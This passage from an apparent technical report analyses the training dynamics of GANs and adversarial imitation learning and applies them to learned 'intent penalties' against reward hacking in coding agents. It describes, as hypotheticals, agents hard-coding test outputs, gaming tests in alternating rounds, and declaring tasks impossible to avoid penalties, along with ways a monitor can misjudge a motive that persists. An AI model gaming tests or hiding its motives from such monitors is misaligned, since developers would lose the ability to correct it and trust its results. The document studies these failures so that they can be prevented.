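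This happens because L is the same for every ψ at θ = 0. When the generator is exactly right, nothing brings the discriminator back to neutral, and any slope left over from earlier training pushes the generator away again. Something similar could happen with an intent penalty. Suppose a coding agent has stopped hard-coding test outputs, and the new data contain nothing that would correct a penalty left over from when it did. Training would then keep pushing the agent away from harmless code that resembles hard-coding, such as lookup tables.

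The counterexample from Mescheder and colleagues applies to data concentrated on a thin part of the space, which they argue is the more realistic case for images. But they note that earlier work had proved local convergence, under certain conditions, for data spread smoothly over the whole space. If the data are spread out but lie close to a thin part of the space, the eigenvalues have real parts just below zero, and training may need impractically small steps to converge.

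### Damping the rotation

One cure is to give the discriminator a reason to return to neutral. A zero-centered gradient penalty subtracts (γ/2) times the squared slope of the discriminator's score from the discriminator's objective. In the Dirac-GAN that slope is ψ itself, so the second equation becomes

dψ/dt = f′(θψ)·θ − γψ

and the eigenvalues become −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²). Their real parts are negative for any γ above zero, so training converges locally if the steps are small enough. Mescheder and colleagues' formulas give the following for simultaneous updates near the equilibrium with a step size of 0.1:

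| γ | Eigenvalues | Change in distance per step | Change per full turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | +0.12% | +17% |
| 0.01 | −0.005 ± 0.5i | +0.07% | +10% |
| 0.2 | −0.1 ± 0.49i | −0.9% | −67% |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | about −5% | no rotation |

The second row shows why the step size must be small enough. For γ below 1, it must be less than 4γ, so a penalty of 0.01 needs steps smaller than 0.04. With a step size of 0.1, the cycle still grows, but more slowly.

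Mescheder and colleagues extend the result to general GANs whose generator can match the data exactly and whose discriminator can detect any departure from that match. For these GANs, penalizing the discriminator's slope at real data points alone, or at generated points alone, is enough for local convergence. With this penalty, they also trained a single GAN on all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, where training without it soon failed.

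However, local convergence doesn't reliably predict how well a penalty works in practice. An older penalty, which pulls the slope toward a fixed nonzero value, doesn't converge on the Dirac-GAN because it pushes the slope away from zero even when the generator is already right. Yet it did well in Mescheder and colleagues' own experiments on small images. They suggest that it may circle the equilibrium so closely that image quality doesn't suffer. A penalty that does converge locally can also fail in practice. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. With the penalty on real images alone, the slope at generated images exploded and training diverged early on. Penalizing the slope at both real and generated images made training stable. They attribute the failure to the proof's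 assumption that training starts near the equilibrium, which is very unlikely.

Gradient penalties are still used when the generator is a policy. *ADP* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to walk, uses one to stabilize its discriminator. ADP's policy, like GAIL's, learns only from a reward, so the Dirac-GAN equations don't describe its training exactly.

### C-GAIL

For adversarial imitation, the most direct analysis of this kind is by Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*. They treat GAIL as a control engineer would treat a machine that oscillates, by writing down its equations of motion and adding a correcting term, or controller. With D as the probability that a situation–action pair came from the expert (their own formulas use the reverse), the equations are

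dD(s,a)/dt = p_expert(s,a)/D(s,a) − p_policy(s,a)/(1 − D(s,a))
dπ(a|s)/dt = ρ(s)·A(s,a)

The first is zero when the discriminator is optimal, at D = p_expert/(p_expert + p_policy). In the second, ρ(s) is how often the policy reaches situation s, and the advantage A(s,a) is how much more reward follows from action a in s than from the policy's average action there.

At GAIL's ideal end point, the policy matches the expert and D is ½ everywhere. The first equation is zero there, but Luo and colleagues prove that the second generally isn't if the objective includes GAIL's bonus for randomness. The discriminator gives every pair the same reward, but the bonus still varies between situations, so the policy would drift away from matching the expert and toward situations in which the expert acts more randomly. This drift disappears without the bonus, which Ho and Ermon mostly left out, so the proof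 cannot explain in general why GAIL oscillates.

Luo and colleagues then design one controller for each equation. The discriminator's controller, −k(D − ½), pulls D toward ½ with strength k. The policy's controller cancels the drift and adds a correction that depends on the ratio of the policy's action probability to the expert's. They prove that, for suitable settings, the two controllers together make the ideal outcome stable in a simplified version of GAIL that includes only one step of each trajectory.

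The policy's controller requires the expert's action probabilities, which GAIL is meant to learn. The practical method, C-GAIL, therefore omits that controller and keeps only the discriminator's, which subtracts a term (k/2)(D − ½)² from the discriminator's objective. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee. It also doesn't directly correct the drift they identified, so its benefits probably come from damping the discriminator, much as the gradient penalty does in the Dirac-GAN.

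The benefits were large on simulated robots. The table shows the average return (total reward) and its standard deviation for ordinary GAIL and C-GAIL.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | C-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2408 | 2087 ± 187 | 2411 ± 21 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3465 | 3293 ± 239 | 3435 ± 50 |
| Hopper | 2631 | 2579 ± 85 | 2636 ± 8 |
| Walker2d | 2631 | 2589 ± 121 | 2633 ± 12 |

Luo and colleagues also added the term to GAIL-DAC, a more data-efficient variant, with four expert demonstrations per task. The range of oscillation in the return fell by a factor of about ten on Ant and more than three on Walker2d. The policy also imitated the expert more closely, and by the end of training the distance between the situations it visited and the expert's was less than half that of the uncontrolled version on all five tasks. In tests on ordinary GAIL, values of k from 0.1 to 10 all reduced the oscillation,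 so the result doesn't depend on careful tuning.

With a third method, based on diffusion models, the controller lowered the average return on Ant from 5143 to 4207. The expert scored 4228, so the lower return is arguably the better imitation. Less oscillation did not always bring the agent close to the expert, though. In the video game Pong, the spread between runs fell by half, but the average score rose only from −1.7 to 0.3, while the expert scored 21.

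Chirra and colleagues observe that most attempts to stabilize adversarial imitation, including this one, change how the discriminator trains. Their own method changes the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. Both approaches are for imitation, where the designer knows what the discriminator should output once training has succeeded. The designer of an intent penalty has no known value to steer the learned model's output toward, because the right output depends on the agent's actual goal.

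### A toy model of an intent penalty

The following minimal model infers a goal, which neither the Dirac-GAN nor GAIL does. It is an illustration written for this report and does not come from a published experiment.

Suppose a coding agent has an unwanted motive of strength h = 1, say an attraction to code that games its tests. In each round, the training program penalizes the motive by λ times the latest estimate of its strength, and the policy adapts fully to the new reward. The intent model then examines the new behavior and infers the agent's net objective, which is the motive minus the penalty:

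next estimate = h − λ·(last estimate)

The first estimate is 0, so there is no penalty in the first round.

| Penalty weight λ | Successive estimates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63, 0.69, … | Settles at 0.67 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … | Alternates |
| 1.5 | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.63, 3.44, … | Diverges |
| 1.5, penalizing only positive estimates | 0, 1, −0.5, 1, −0.5, 1, … | Alternates |

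Every row has an equilibrium at h/(1 + λ), but in the first three rows each round multiplies the distance from it by −λ. The last row is the most realistic, since a developer is unlikely to reward an agent for a negative estimate. In one round the agent games the tests and the intent model detects it. The penalty makes gaming unattractive, so the agent works honestly in the next round. The intent model then detects no sign of the motive, so the penalty disappears and the agent games the tests again.

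The same mathematics describes a bank that keeps retraining a credit model while loan applicants adjust their finances to suit it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of feedback, in which a model's predictions change the data it later learns from. The paper proves that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The threshold depends on the curvature of the loss function, and for squared error it is 1. The strength of the response in the toy model is λ, so the condition becomes λ < 1, which agrees with the table.

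Their theorem requires a smooth loss that is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount. If either property is missing, retraining can fail to converge even when feedback is weak, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the same warning. A neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its weights, so the theorem would not guarantee convergence for a real intent model, even with a small penalty weight.

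#### Averaging old and new estimates

A developer can slow the intent model down by moving the estimate only a fraction a of the way toward each new inference:

next estimate = (1 − a)·(last estimate) + a·(h − λ·(last estimate))

Each round now multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 − a(1 + λ), so the estimates converge whenever a(1 + λ) is less than 2. The estimates diverged before at λ = 1.5, but with a = 0.5 they go 0, 0.5, 0.375, 0.406 and settle at 0.4. At λ = 9, a would have to be below 0.2.

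Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a much more general result about averaging. If a no-regret algorithm produces a series of models, choosing among them at random is stable in the long run, however the data respond, in the sense that no single model would have fitted the resulting data better on average. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts more than ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest data makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever, while retraining on the whole history settles at ½. An intent model that was stable in this sense would fit the behavior of a penalized agent well, but it might still misrepresent the agent's motive.

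#### The motive does not change

The true motive stays at 1 in every run of the toy model, so when the estimates settle at 0.67, they are a third too low. The error grows with the penalty. At λ = 9, with enough averaging to keep the system stable, the estimate settles at 0.1. A developer who took this as a measure of the motive would conclude that training had removed 90% of it, but the motive is unchanged and the penalty is offsetting 0.9 of it. If later training dropped the penalty, the gaming would return at full strength.

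The equilibrium penalty also doesn't fully remove the agent's attraction to gaming. The net attraction is h/(1 + λ), which is above zero for any λ. If the penalty removed the attraction completely, the intent model would infer that there was nothing to penalize.

There is a simple fix in this idealized case. The developer knows what penalty was in force when the agent produced the data, and can add it back to the inferred objective:

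next estimate = (h − λ·(last estimate)) + λ·(last estimate) = h

The estimate is then correct after one round and stays correct for any λ, and a weight above 1 deters gaming permanently. This holds only if the agent has learned the whole penalty. If the policy has learned only half of it when the intent model is updated, the net objective is h − 0.5·λ·(last estimate), and adding back the full penalty gives h + 0.5·λ·(last estimate). At λ = 1, the estimates climb to 2, twice the true strength. At λ = 2, they rise by 1 every round without limit.

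Averaging cannot fix this, because each error now leads to another in the same direction. Slowing the intent model's updates only delays the divergence. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows more generally that when the data respond too strongly to the model, retraining by gradient steps can fail to converge whatever step sizes the developer chooses.

### Penalty weight and update speed

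The toy model predicts that training with an intent penalty will cycle when the penalty's weight is high and the developer completely refits the intent model on the latest behavior. This cycle cannot occur if the intent model is frozen. The threshold weight is λ = 1, where the penalty on a correctly estimated motive cancels the motive's attraction. Lowering the weight below this threshold is a poor fix, because the penalty could not then deter the agent even if the estimate were right. In a training log, unwanted behavior and low estimates would alternate from one refit to the next.

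Long gaps between refits should make the cycle worse. If the policy moves only a fraction of the way toward its new optimum before the next refit, the effect is the same as averaging with a equal to that fraction. Frequent refits with small policy updates should therefore be more stable than rare refits with full retraining in between. The Dirac-GAN keeps rotating at any speed because its discriminator has no definite right answer once the generator matches the data, while the toy intent model has one for any given behavior. A model that estimates the strength of a motive is probably closer to the toy case. A probe that a developer keeps retraining to separate wanted from unwanted behavior may be closer to the Dirac-GAN, since the data no longer determine what the probe should detect once the policy has removed the difference.

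These predictions assume that the intent model measures the agent's net objective without noise and on the same scale as the penalty. Inverse reinforcement learning roughly fits this description, except that its results are ambiguous. A probe that detected the motive itself, whether or not the agent acted on it, would return 1 in every round and would not cycle. The toy model also has only one motive and one way of acting on it, so it leaves out movement between distinct strategies.

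The most doubtful assumption is that the motive stays the same during training. The penalty might weaken it, as the developer intends, and the estimates would then fall because there would be less of it to detect.

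## When the discriminator wins too easily or memorizes its data

In the toy model of cycling, every refit gave an accurate reading of the agent. Real learned models are often less accurate, and their errors can ruin training even without cycling. In GANs and adversarial imitation, a discriminator may separate the two kinds of data so completely that its output no longer ranks the policy's attempts. It may also memorize its training examples, or rely on a feature that has little to do with the task. These faults are easy to confuse because each can leave the agent badly trained, but they need different remedies.

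### Perfect discrimination

A reward helps a policy only if better attempts earn more than worse ones. A discriminator instead learns to tell expert data from policy data. If every attempt by the policy is easy to recognize, the best discriminator gives all of them, even the nearly correct ones, a near-zero probability of being expert data.

A constant reward teaches nothing. Policy-gradient algorithms, the usual kind in this field, move the policy in the direction E_π[r·∇log π(a|s)], which makes actions with high reward r more likely. If r is the same number c for every action, that direction is

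c·Σ π(a|s)·∇log π(a|s) = c·∇Σ π(a|s) = c·∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1.

In practice the discriminator's output is never exactly constant, and the reward formula determines how much the small differences matter. Suppose the discriminator gives one motion a probability of 0.0001 and another 0.000001. Under GAIL's formula, −log(1 − D), both rewards are practically zero, so the reward is flat. Under log D, another common choice, they are −9.2 and −13.8. The policy would then train on a large gap in reward that comes from two tiny probabilities. The discriminator's training does little to make the difference between them accurate, so the reward can be erratic even with perfect discrimination.

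In *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) tested how quickly a discriminator reaches this point. They trained a simulated humanoid to walk with adversarial motion priors (AMP), a relative of GAIL whose discriminator classifies changes in body position without using the actions behind them. The demonstrations were 74 motion-capture clips. After 0.5, 2 or 5 million training samples, they paused the policy's training and retrained the discriminator to separate the policy's motions from the expert's. Its accuracy reached 100% within 75 iterations each time, and its predictions for the policy's motions dropped to zero.

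In a second test, Diwan and colleagues paused the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples and let the existing discriminator continue training. The rewards for the unchanged policy varied widely from one rollout to the next, though less so when the policy had trained for longer. Their explanation is that a discriminator learns only to separate expert motions from the current policy's, so its output for anything else is arbitrary. As the policy's motions get closer to the expert ones, fewer new motions fall outside both sets. Some of the variation must also come from differences between the rollouts themselves, which the test does not separate out.

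AMP works despite this problem. In the same paper's main comparison, it matched NEAR on walking, with an average pose error of 0.51 meters for both, and did better on the two tasks with only one demonstration clip. NEAR learns its rewards from the expert data alone, before the policy starts training, so it has no discriminator to saturate. Diwan and colleagues call it an open question why adversarial methods perform so well, and suggest that the constantly changing inputs may keep the discriminator from becoming perfect. In ordinary training the policy changes after each round of discriminator updates, whereas the tests kept it fixed.

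If that suggestion is right, a refreshed intent model is at more risk than a concurrent one, since a developer who refits it fully between long stretches of policy training comes close to the conditions of the paused tests. But perfect accuracy is harmful only when the model classifies all of the policy's behavior the same way. An intent model that perfectly separated an agent's cheating from its honest work would be ideal. The penalty fails to discourage cheating if the developer instead trains the model to separate the agent's behavior from trusted examples, and it gives every one of the agent's trajectories an unwantedness score of 1. In the earlier coding example, with a penalty weight of 2, cheating would then earn 1 − 2 = −1 and honest work would average 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so cheating would still be ahead by 0.5, as it was without a penalty.

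### BigGAN and memorization

The best-known case of memorization comes from BigGAN, an image generator that Brock, Donahue and Simonyan presented in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018). They took an existing GAN for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, multiplied its batch size by eight and roughly doubled its number of parameters. These and other changes raised the Inception Score, which rates how recognizable the generated images are, from 52.5 to about 99. They also made training collapse after about 165,000 iterations, whereas the original network had trained for a million without trouble on batches of up to 1,024 images. During the collapse, image quality fell from its peak to its lowest point within a few hundred iterations.

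Shortly before a collapse, the discriminator's loss was close to zero. To find out whether it had memorized the training set, Brock and colleagues took discriminators from before a collapse and tested them on real photographs. They classified more than 98% of the training images as real. On validation images, which they had not trained on, their accuracy was only 50% to 55%, no better than guessing.

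Memorization probably wasn't the whole cause of the collapse, because strong regularization prevented it even though validation accuracy was this low whichever regularization method they used. Strong regularization also lowered the Inception Score, however. The gradient penalty that Mescheder and colleagues proposed made training stable at its recommended strength but cut the score by 45%, and the weakest setting that still prevented sudden collapse cut it by 20%. More data seemed to help without this drop. On a set of 292 million images, about a hundred times the size of ImageNet, training stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of iterations.

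Brock and colleagues also tried intervening shortly before a collapse. When they froze the generator and kept training the discriminator, training stayed stable and the discriminator's loss slowly approached zero. When they froze the discriminator, the generator collapsed at once and the discriminator's loss rose above 300, from a normal range of 0 to 3. Since the real images had not changed, a loss that high means the frozen discriminator was scoring ruined images as overwhelmingly real. Lowering only the discriminator's learning rate also caused immediate collapse. A discriminator that had memorized its data was therefore still useful as long as it kept up with the generator.

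They did not regard memorization as a defect either, because they thought a discriminator's job is to distill the training data into a useful signal for the generator, and that it does not have to generalize. The results partly support this view. The real photographs nearest to the generator's samples were visibly different from them, so the generator had not copied its training images.

### Small datasets

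Memorization does more damage when data are scarce. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, trained a GAN called StyleGAN2 on subsets of a collection of 70,000 faces. Every run started the same way, but image quality eventually began to get worse, and this happened earlier with less data. At about the same point, the discriminator's scores for real and generated images stopped overlapping. Its scores for validation images, which are also real, drifted toward those of the generated ones. Without a remedy, quality was generally poor with fewer than 30,000 training images.

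In these experiments, adaptive discriminator augmentation worked against overfitting. The training program randomly flips, rotates, shifts, stretches or recolors both real and generated images before they reach the discriminator, so that the discriminator rarely receives the same picture twice. The program applies each change with probability p. It raises p when the discriminator gives positive scores to more than about 80% of the training images, a sign of memorization, and lowers it otherwise. Using a smaller discriminator, which has less room to memorize, generally made the images worse and did not stop the overfitting.

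The distortions can leak into the generator's output if p is too high. If the program rotated every image by a random multiple of 90 degrees, training would not correct a generator that produced sideways faces. If it leaves some images unrotated, upright faces are more common among the real images, and the generator has to match that. In practice, leaks were unlikely when p was below 0.8.

The table gives results for networks trained from scratch on small datasets. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. FID is biased for small datasets, so Karras and colleagues prefer the kernel inception distance (KID), shown here multiplied by 1,000.

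| Dataset | Images | FID, ordinary | FID, adaptive | KID, ordinary | KID, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in museum art | 1,336 | 57.26 | 18.22 | 35.66 | 2.41 |
| Breast tissue slides | 1,944 | 97.72 | 15.71 | 89.76 | 2.88 |
| Wild animals | 4,738 | 3.48 | 3.05 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Dogs | 4,739 | 19.37 | 7.40 | 9.62 | 1.16 |
| Cats | 5,153 | 5.13 | 3.55 | 1.54 | 0.66 |

Results depend on more than the number of images. The dog and wild-animal sets are almost the same size, yet ordinary training did far worse on dogs. The tissue slides are overlapping crops from only 162 originals, so they contain less variety than the same number of separate images would. Every type of augmentation, the remedy for scarce data, made the results worse on the full face collection, which mirroring had doubled to 140,000 images.

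GANs trained from scratch on fewer than 100 images overfit drastically even with dynamic augmentation, according to *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, a survey by De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025).

### Few labeled examples of bad goals

Developers are likely to have few labeled examples of an unwanted goal. *IR³*, for instance, needs about 100 to 500 for each kind of cheating. These numbers aren't directly comparable to image counts, because an intent model can start from a language model that already represents much of what matters, and a small probe has less capacity to memorize than an image discriminator. Still, a flexible intent model fitted to a few hundred examples is clearly at risk of memorizing them.

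Memorization would also do more harm in an intent model than in BigGAN's discriminator. A generator can learn from a discriminator that fails on new photographs, because the discriminator never has to judge any during training. An intent model constantly has to judge new behavior, and its purpose is to recognize unwanted goals in unfamiliar forms.

The kind of error depends on which examples are scarce. Suppose a developer has 300 labeled cases of cheating and treats the agent's other output as acceptable. A discriminator that memorized those cases would give a low cheating score to anything else, including new ways of cheating, so the penalty would teach the agent to avoid only the old ones. If the developer instead has a small fixed set of trusted honest work and treats the agent's output as suspect, a discriminator that memorized that set would penalize honest solutions that look unfamiliar.

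Refitting makes memorization worse. With 300 labeled examples, 100 of them in each update, and 10,000 updates over a training run, the model would train on each example more than 3,000 times. A developer who trains an intent model once and then freezes it can stop when accuracy on held-out examples begins to fall, but a model trained alongside the agent has no natural stopping point.

Karras and colleagues describe a measure of overfitting that a developer could adapt:

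r_v = (average score on training examples − average score on validation examples) / (average score on training examples − average score on generated examples)

The measure r_v is 0 when the model scores real examples the same whether or not it has trained on them, and 1 when it scores unfamiliar real examples the same as generated ones. For an intent model, labeled examples of cheating would replace the real examples, and the agent's honest work would replace the generated ones. If the average scores were 4 for cheating in the training set, 1 for held-out cheating and −2 for honest work, r_v would be 3/6, or 0.5. The measure requires holding out labeled examples that could otherwise be used for training. It also can't detect a failure on kinds of cheating that nobody has labeled.

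### Incidental features

A discriminator can also train the policy toward the wrong behavior while every measure in the training log looks normal. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) report a likely case in *KlaskTron-IL*, a benchmark based on Klask, a tabletop game in which two players move magnetic pegs to knock a ball into each other's goal. They trained GAIL on it in simulation for about 5 million steps and froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the policy's data rose above 75%.

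Training was numerically stable, but the agent played passively and drifted toward the center of the board. About 20% of its games against itself ended with a peg stuck in a goal, compared with 16% for a policy that copied recorded human actions. It did outscore that policy by about 1.36 goals to 1 when the two played each other. The agent's problems didn't show in the discriminator's metrics. The discriminator's loss was about 0.68 and its accuracy 55% to 60%, close to the loss of ln 2 (0.693) and accuracy of 50% for a discriminator that outputs 0.5 for everything, which is what GAIL should produce when the policy matches the expert.

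Sohm and colleagues tested what the discriminator had learned by taking recorded expert situations and changing only the distance between peg and ball. The discriminator's score fell steadily as the distance grew, so it had correctly learned that experts stay close to the ball. But its probability varied only between 0.50 and 0.52 across all the distances tested. Under GAIL's original formula, that would change the reward by about 0.05 on top of a constant of about 0.69.

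The poor play may have a cause other than the weak signal. The synthetic expert in the benchmark never commands a speed above 0.2 meters per second, while the GAIL agent could go up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. Sohm and colleagues acknowledge that the discriminator may have told the two apart by the size of their actions alone, which has little to do with playing well. But a discriminator that used such an obvious difference should have been right nearly every time, although the rule that froze it at 75% might have prevented that. Because the results come from a single trained policy, they show that a normal loss can accompany poor behavior but don't establish the cause.

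Orsini and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared demonstrations by people with demonstrations by trained agents. Giving the discriminator actions as well as situations improved performance on most tasks with agent demonstrations, but worsened it with human demonstrations. The people in the recordings stopped when they considered the task done, while the imitating agent had to act for exactly 200 steps. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this forced the agent to make similar movements at a different speed, which would give the discriminator an easy cue unrelated to skill.

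For an intent model, an incidental feature might be the length of a transcript or the coding style of whoever wrote the examples of cheating. If all those examples came from one older model, the intent model could learn to recognize that model's style. A developer could test for this as Sohm and colleagues did, by changing one feature of a trajectory at a time and checking whether the inferred goal changes.

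### Regularizers and learning rates

The broadest evidence on how to keep a discriminator useful comes from the same comparison of more than 500,000 agents. Orsini and colleagues used ten tasks, built from eight simulated environments and demonstrations by trained agents or people. Each task had 11 demonstrations, and training used only every twentieth step of each. They varied more than 50 design choices at random and compared the 95th percentile of performance for each option, which is roughly what a developer could expect from the best of 13 random configurations.

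Among these choices were seven regularizers, which are methods that limit how sharply or how confidently a discriminator can separate its data:

| Regularizer | What it does | Best with a very slow discriminator? |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | Rescales each layer's weights so that small input changes have limited effect | No |
| Gradient penalty | Penalizes unwanted slopes in the output between expert and policy data | No |
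| Dropout | Switches off random inputs and hidden units during training | No |
| Weight decay | Shrinks the weights toward zero | No |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of expert and policy data with blended labels | No |
| Positive-unlabeled loss | Treats policy data as a mixture of good and bad behavior | Yes |
| Entropy bonus | Rewards less confident outputs | Yes |

Spectral normalization did best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay performed about equally well, only slightly behind it. This surprised Orsini and colleagues, who had not seen dropout or weight decay in earlier work on adversarial imitation. Dropout and weight decay both worked best at high strength, with dropout removing half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units. Regularization made little or no difference on the four easiest tasks, so a method that looks unnecessary in simple tests may be needed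 on harder ones.

The last column of the table shows that the discriminator's best learning rate was 0.000001 with the positive-unlabeled loss, the entropy bonus or no regularizer, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's best rate. These are the cases in which nothing constrains the inside of the network, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that slow learning then acts as a regularizer.

Slowing the discriminator led to immediate collapse in BigGAN, but under different conditions. Brock and colleagues slowed it in the middle of training, shortly before an expected collapse, whereas Orsini and colleagues' agents had a slow discriminator from the start. BigGAN's generator also learned from gradients that passed through the discriminator, while the agents received only a numerical reward. A slow intent model is therefore probably safer when the penalty enters through the reward than when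 gradients pass through a probe.

Human demonstrations benefited more from regularization than synthetic ones did, and they worked better with smaller discriminators and lower learning rates. This suggests that a discriminator overfits more easily to a person's habits than to a trained agent's. People pause to think, for example, and may act differently in the same situation. The finding comes from only two environments, but it matters for intent models because their labels would often come from people.

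Starting with a good policy didn't help much either. Orsini and colleagues pretrained some policies to copy the demonstrations, but these policies usually deteriorated quickly once adversarial training began. The discriminator and the critic, a network that estimates future reward, both started with random weights, so the first updates followed a meaningless signal. A capable language model could deteriorate in a similar way if a developer attached an untrained intent model to it. Training the intent model and the critic before applying the penalty would be a sensible precaution.

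### The sign of a per-step reward

Even a well-regularized discriminator can lead the agent to learn the wrong behavior if its reward always has the same sign. GAIL's reward is always positive, which favors long episodes, while log D is always negative and favors short ones. Orsini and colleagues found that log D often did worst on the five tasks where an episode ended early if the agent failed, for instance by falling over.

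An intent penalty applied at every step acts like a negative reward and can favor quitting early. If an agent can finish a task in 50 steps for a reward of 1, or give up after 5 steps and earn nothing, and the intent model subtracts 0.1 per step either way, then finishing gives a total of −4 and giving up gives −0.5.

| | Gives up after 5 steps | Finishes after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 1 |
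| Total penalty at 0.1 per step | −0.5 | −5 |
| Total reward | −0.5 | −4 |
| Total reward if the 0.1 were a bonus | 0.5 | 6 |

Giving up scores 3.5 higher than finishing, although the intent model rates both kinds of behavior the same. Finishing takes 45 more penalized steps, so it scores higher only if the penalty is below 1/45, or about 0.022 per step. Even a small error by the intent model can produce a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty weight of 2, an unwantedness score of 0.05 is enough, and a model that outputs probabilities never reaches exactly zero, even for innocent behavior.

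The standard correction in imitation learning, which Orsini and colleagues also used, is the absorbing state, an artificial final state where the training program keeps the agent after an episode ends. The discriminator continues to assign rewards there, so the agent can no longer avoid them by ending early. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 for each of the 45 unused steps would bring the total for giving up to −5, and finishing would score higher, at −4. A discriminator can learn what reward to assign to the final state from the expert's episodes, which also end there, but an intent model has no behavior to interpret after the agent has stopped, so the developer would have to set the penalty by hand.

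Simpler corrections have side effects. Averaging the penalty over the episode removes the incentive to stop but lets an agent dilute bad behavior with harmless steps. If only one step is penalized, with a score of 1, the average is 0.2 over 5 steps and 0.02 over 50. Subtracting a typical score gives better-than-usual steps a small bonus, so a well-behaved agent has a reason to prolong the episode. Applying a single penalty to the whole episode avoids both problems but gives the agent less information about which step was at fault.

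Without a correction, the agent will probably learn to stop early, for instance by declaring a coding task impossible. This could look like progress in the training log. In the example, the total penalty per episode would fall from 5 to 0.5 while the penalty per step stayed at 0.1. A developer who tracked only the total would see a tenfold improvement that came entirely from shorter episodes.

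## Mode collapse and movement between strategies

Even with an accurate discriminator and a reward that doesn't depend on episode length, a policy may narrow to a few of the behaviors it should produce. This is called mode collapse, and it also happens in generators, as when a face generator makes only a handful of different faces. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of it in 2014 as "the Helvetica scenario", which they expected when the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator.

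Each policy update responds to the current discriminator, not to the whole reference distribution. Against a fixed discriminator, the best response is always to produce whatever scores highest. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) therefore describes each generator update in ordinary GAN training as a partial collapse toward a single point.

### An expert who passes on both sides

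Suppose an expert driver passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, while the policy always goes left. The best discriminator, D* = p_expert/(p_expert + p_policy), gives left a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3 and right a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0) = 1. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is then 0.41 for left and infinite for right. If the policy still goes right occasionally, the reward for right is finite but much higher than for left:

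| Policy goes left | D*, left | D*, right | Reward, left | Reward, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 3.93 |
| 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1% of the time | 0.98 | 0.34 | 3.93 | 0.41 |

A policy that trains to its optimum against the discriminator in the first row learns to go right every time instead of alternating. Once the discriminator adapts, the third row applies and the policy switches back to going left. Making small policy updates and training a fresh discriminator after each one would avoid this, because the advantage of going right shrinks as the policy does it more often. But a policy that never goes right never receives the reward for it, and may keep going left permanently.

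Metz and colleagues observed the jumping in a small GAN trained on points from eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator moved from cluster to cluster and never covered more than one at a time, which they compare to rock-paper-scissors. Their remedy, unrolling, simulates several future discriminator updates and includes their effect in the generator's gradient. On a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image, simulating ten updates raised the number of kinds generated from 628 to 817. With a discriminator half as large, the number rose from 31 to 327, but the generator still missed most of the 1,000 kinds.

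A generator benefits from returning to an old cluster only if the discriminator can no longer detect its samples there. Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, attribute this loss of detection to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. They saved sets of generated digits at intervals during a GAN's training, then trained a single new discriminator on each set in turn. Its accuracy on each set dropped steeply after it trained on the next.

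They also tested remedies on the eight clusters, using a score on which the real data gets about 7.87. An ordinary GAN scored 2.84. Keeping the discriminator's weights close to their running average raised this to 7.31, and protecting the weights that mattered most for recognizing older samples raised it to 7.67. Shrinking the weights, which preserves no memory, reached 5.97, so part of the improvement probably comes from ordinary regularization. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, also link forgetting to mode collapse, and find that forgetting can prevent convergence even when the target distribution never changes.

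Removing the discriminator doesn't always solve the problem. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a robot policy that learns by removing noise from demonstrated actions, without an adversary. The task was to rotate a T-shaped object, and every training batch contained equal numbers of clockwise and counterclockwise demonstrations. In each of the ten training runs, the policy rotated the object in the same direction almost every time, and that direction differed between runs.

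### How the divergence treats missing behavior

The reward formula affects which kinds of incomplete imitation training prefers. Orsini and colleagues match each formula to a divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. With an optimal discriminator and episodes of equal length, GAIL's reward minimizes the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between policy and expert. The alternative, log D − log(1 − D), minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from policy to expert. With π for the policy's distribution, E for the expert's and M for the average of the two, these are

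KL(π ‖ E) = Σ π·log(π/E)
JS(π, E) = ½·KL(π ‖ M) + ½·KL(E ‖ M)

The KL formula weights each term by how often the policy shows a behavior, so a behavior the policy never shows contributes nothing. Omitting it raises the KL only indirectly, because the policy must then do something else more often than the expert does. JS has a second part, weighted by the expert's frequencies, that penalizes the omission directly.

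The table compares two flawed policies with the expert who passes on both sides and never hits the obstacle.

| Policy | KL, policy to expert | JS | KL, expert to policy |
|---|---|---|---|
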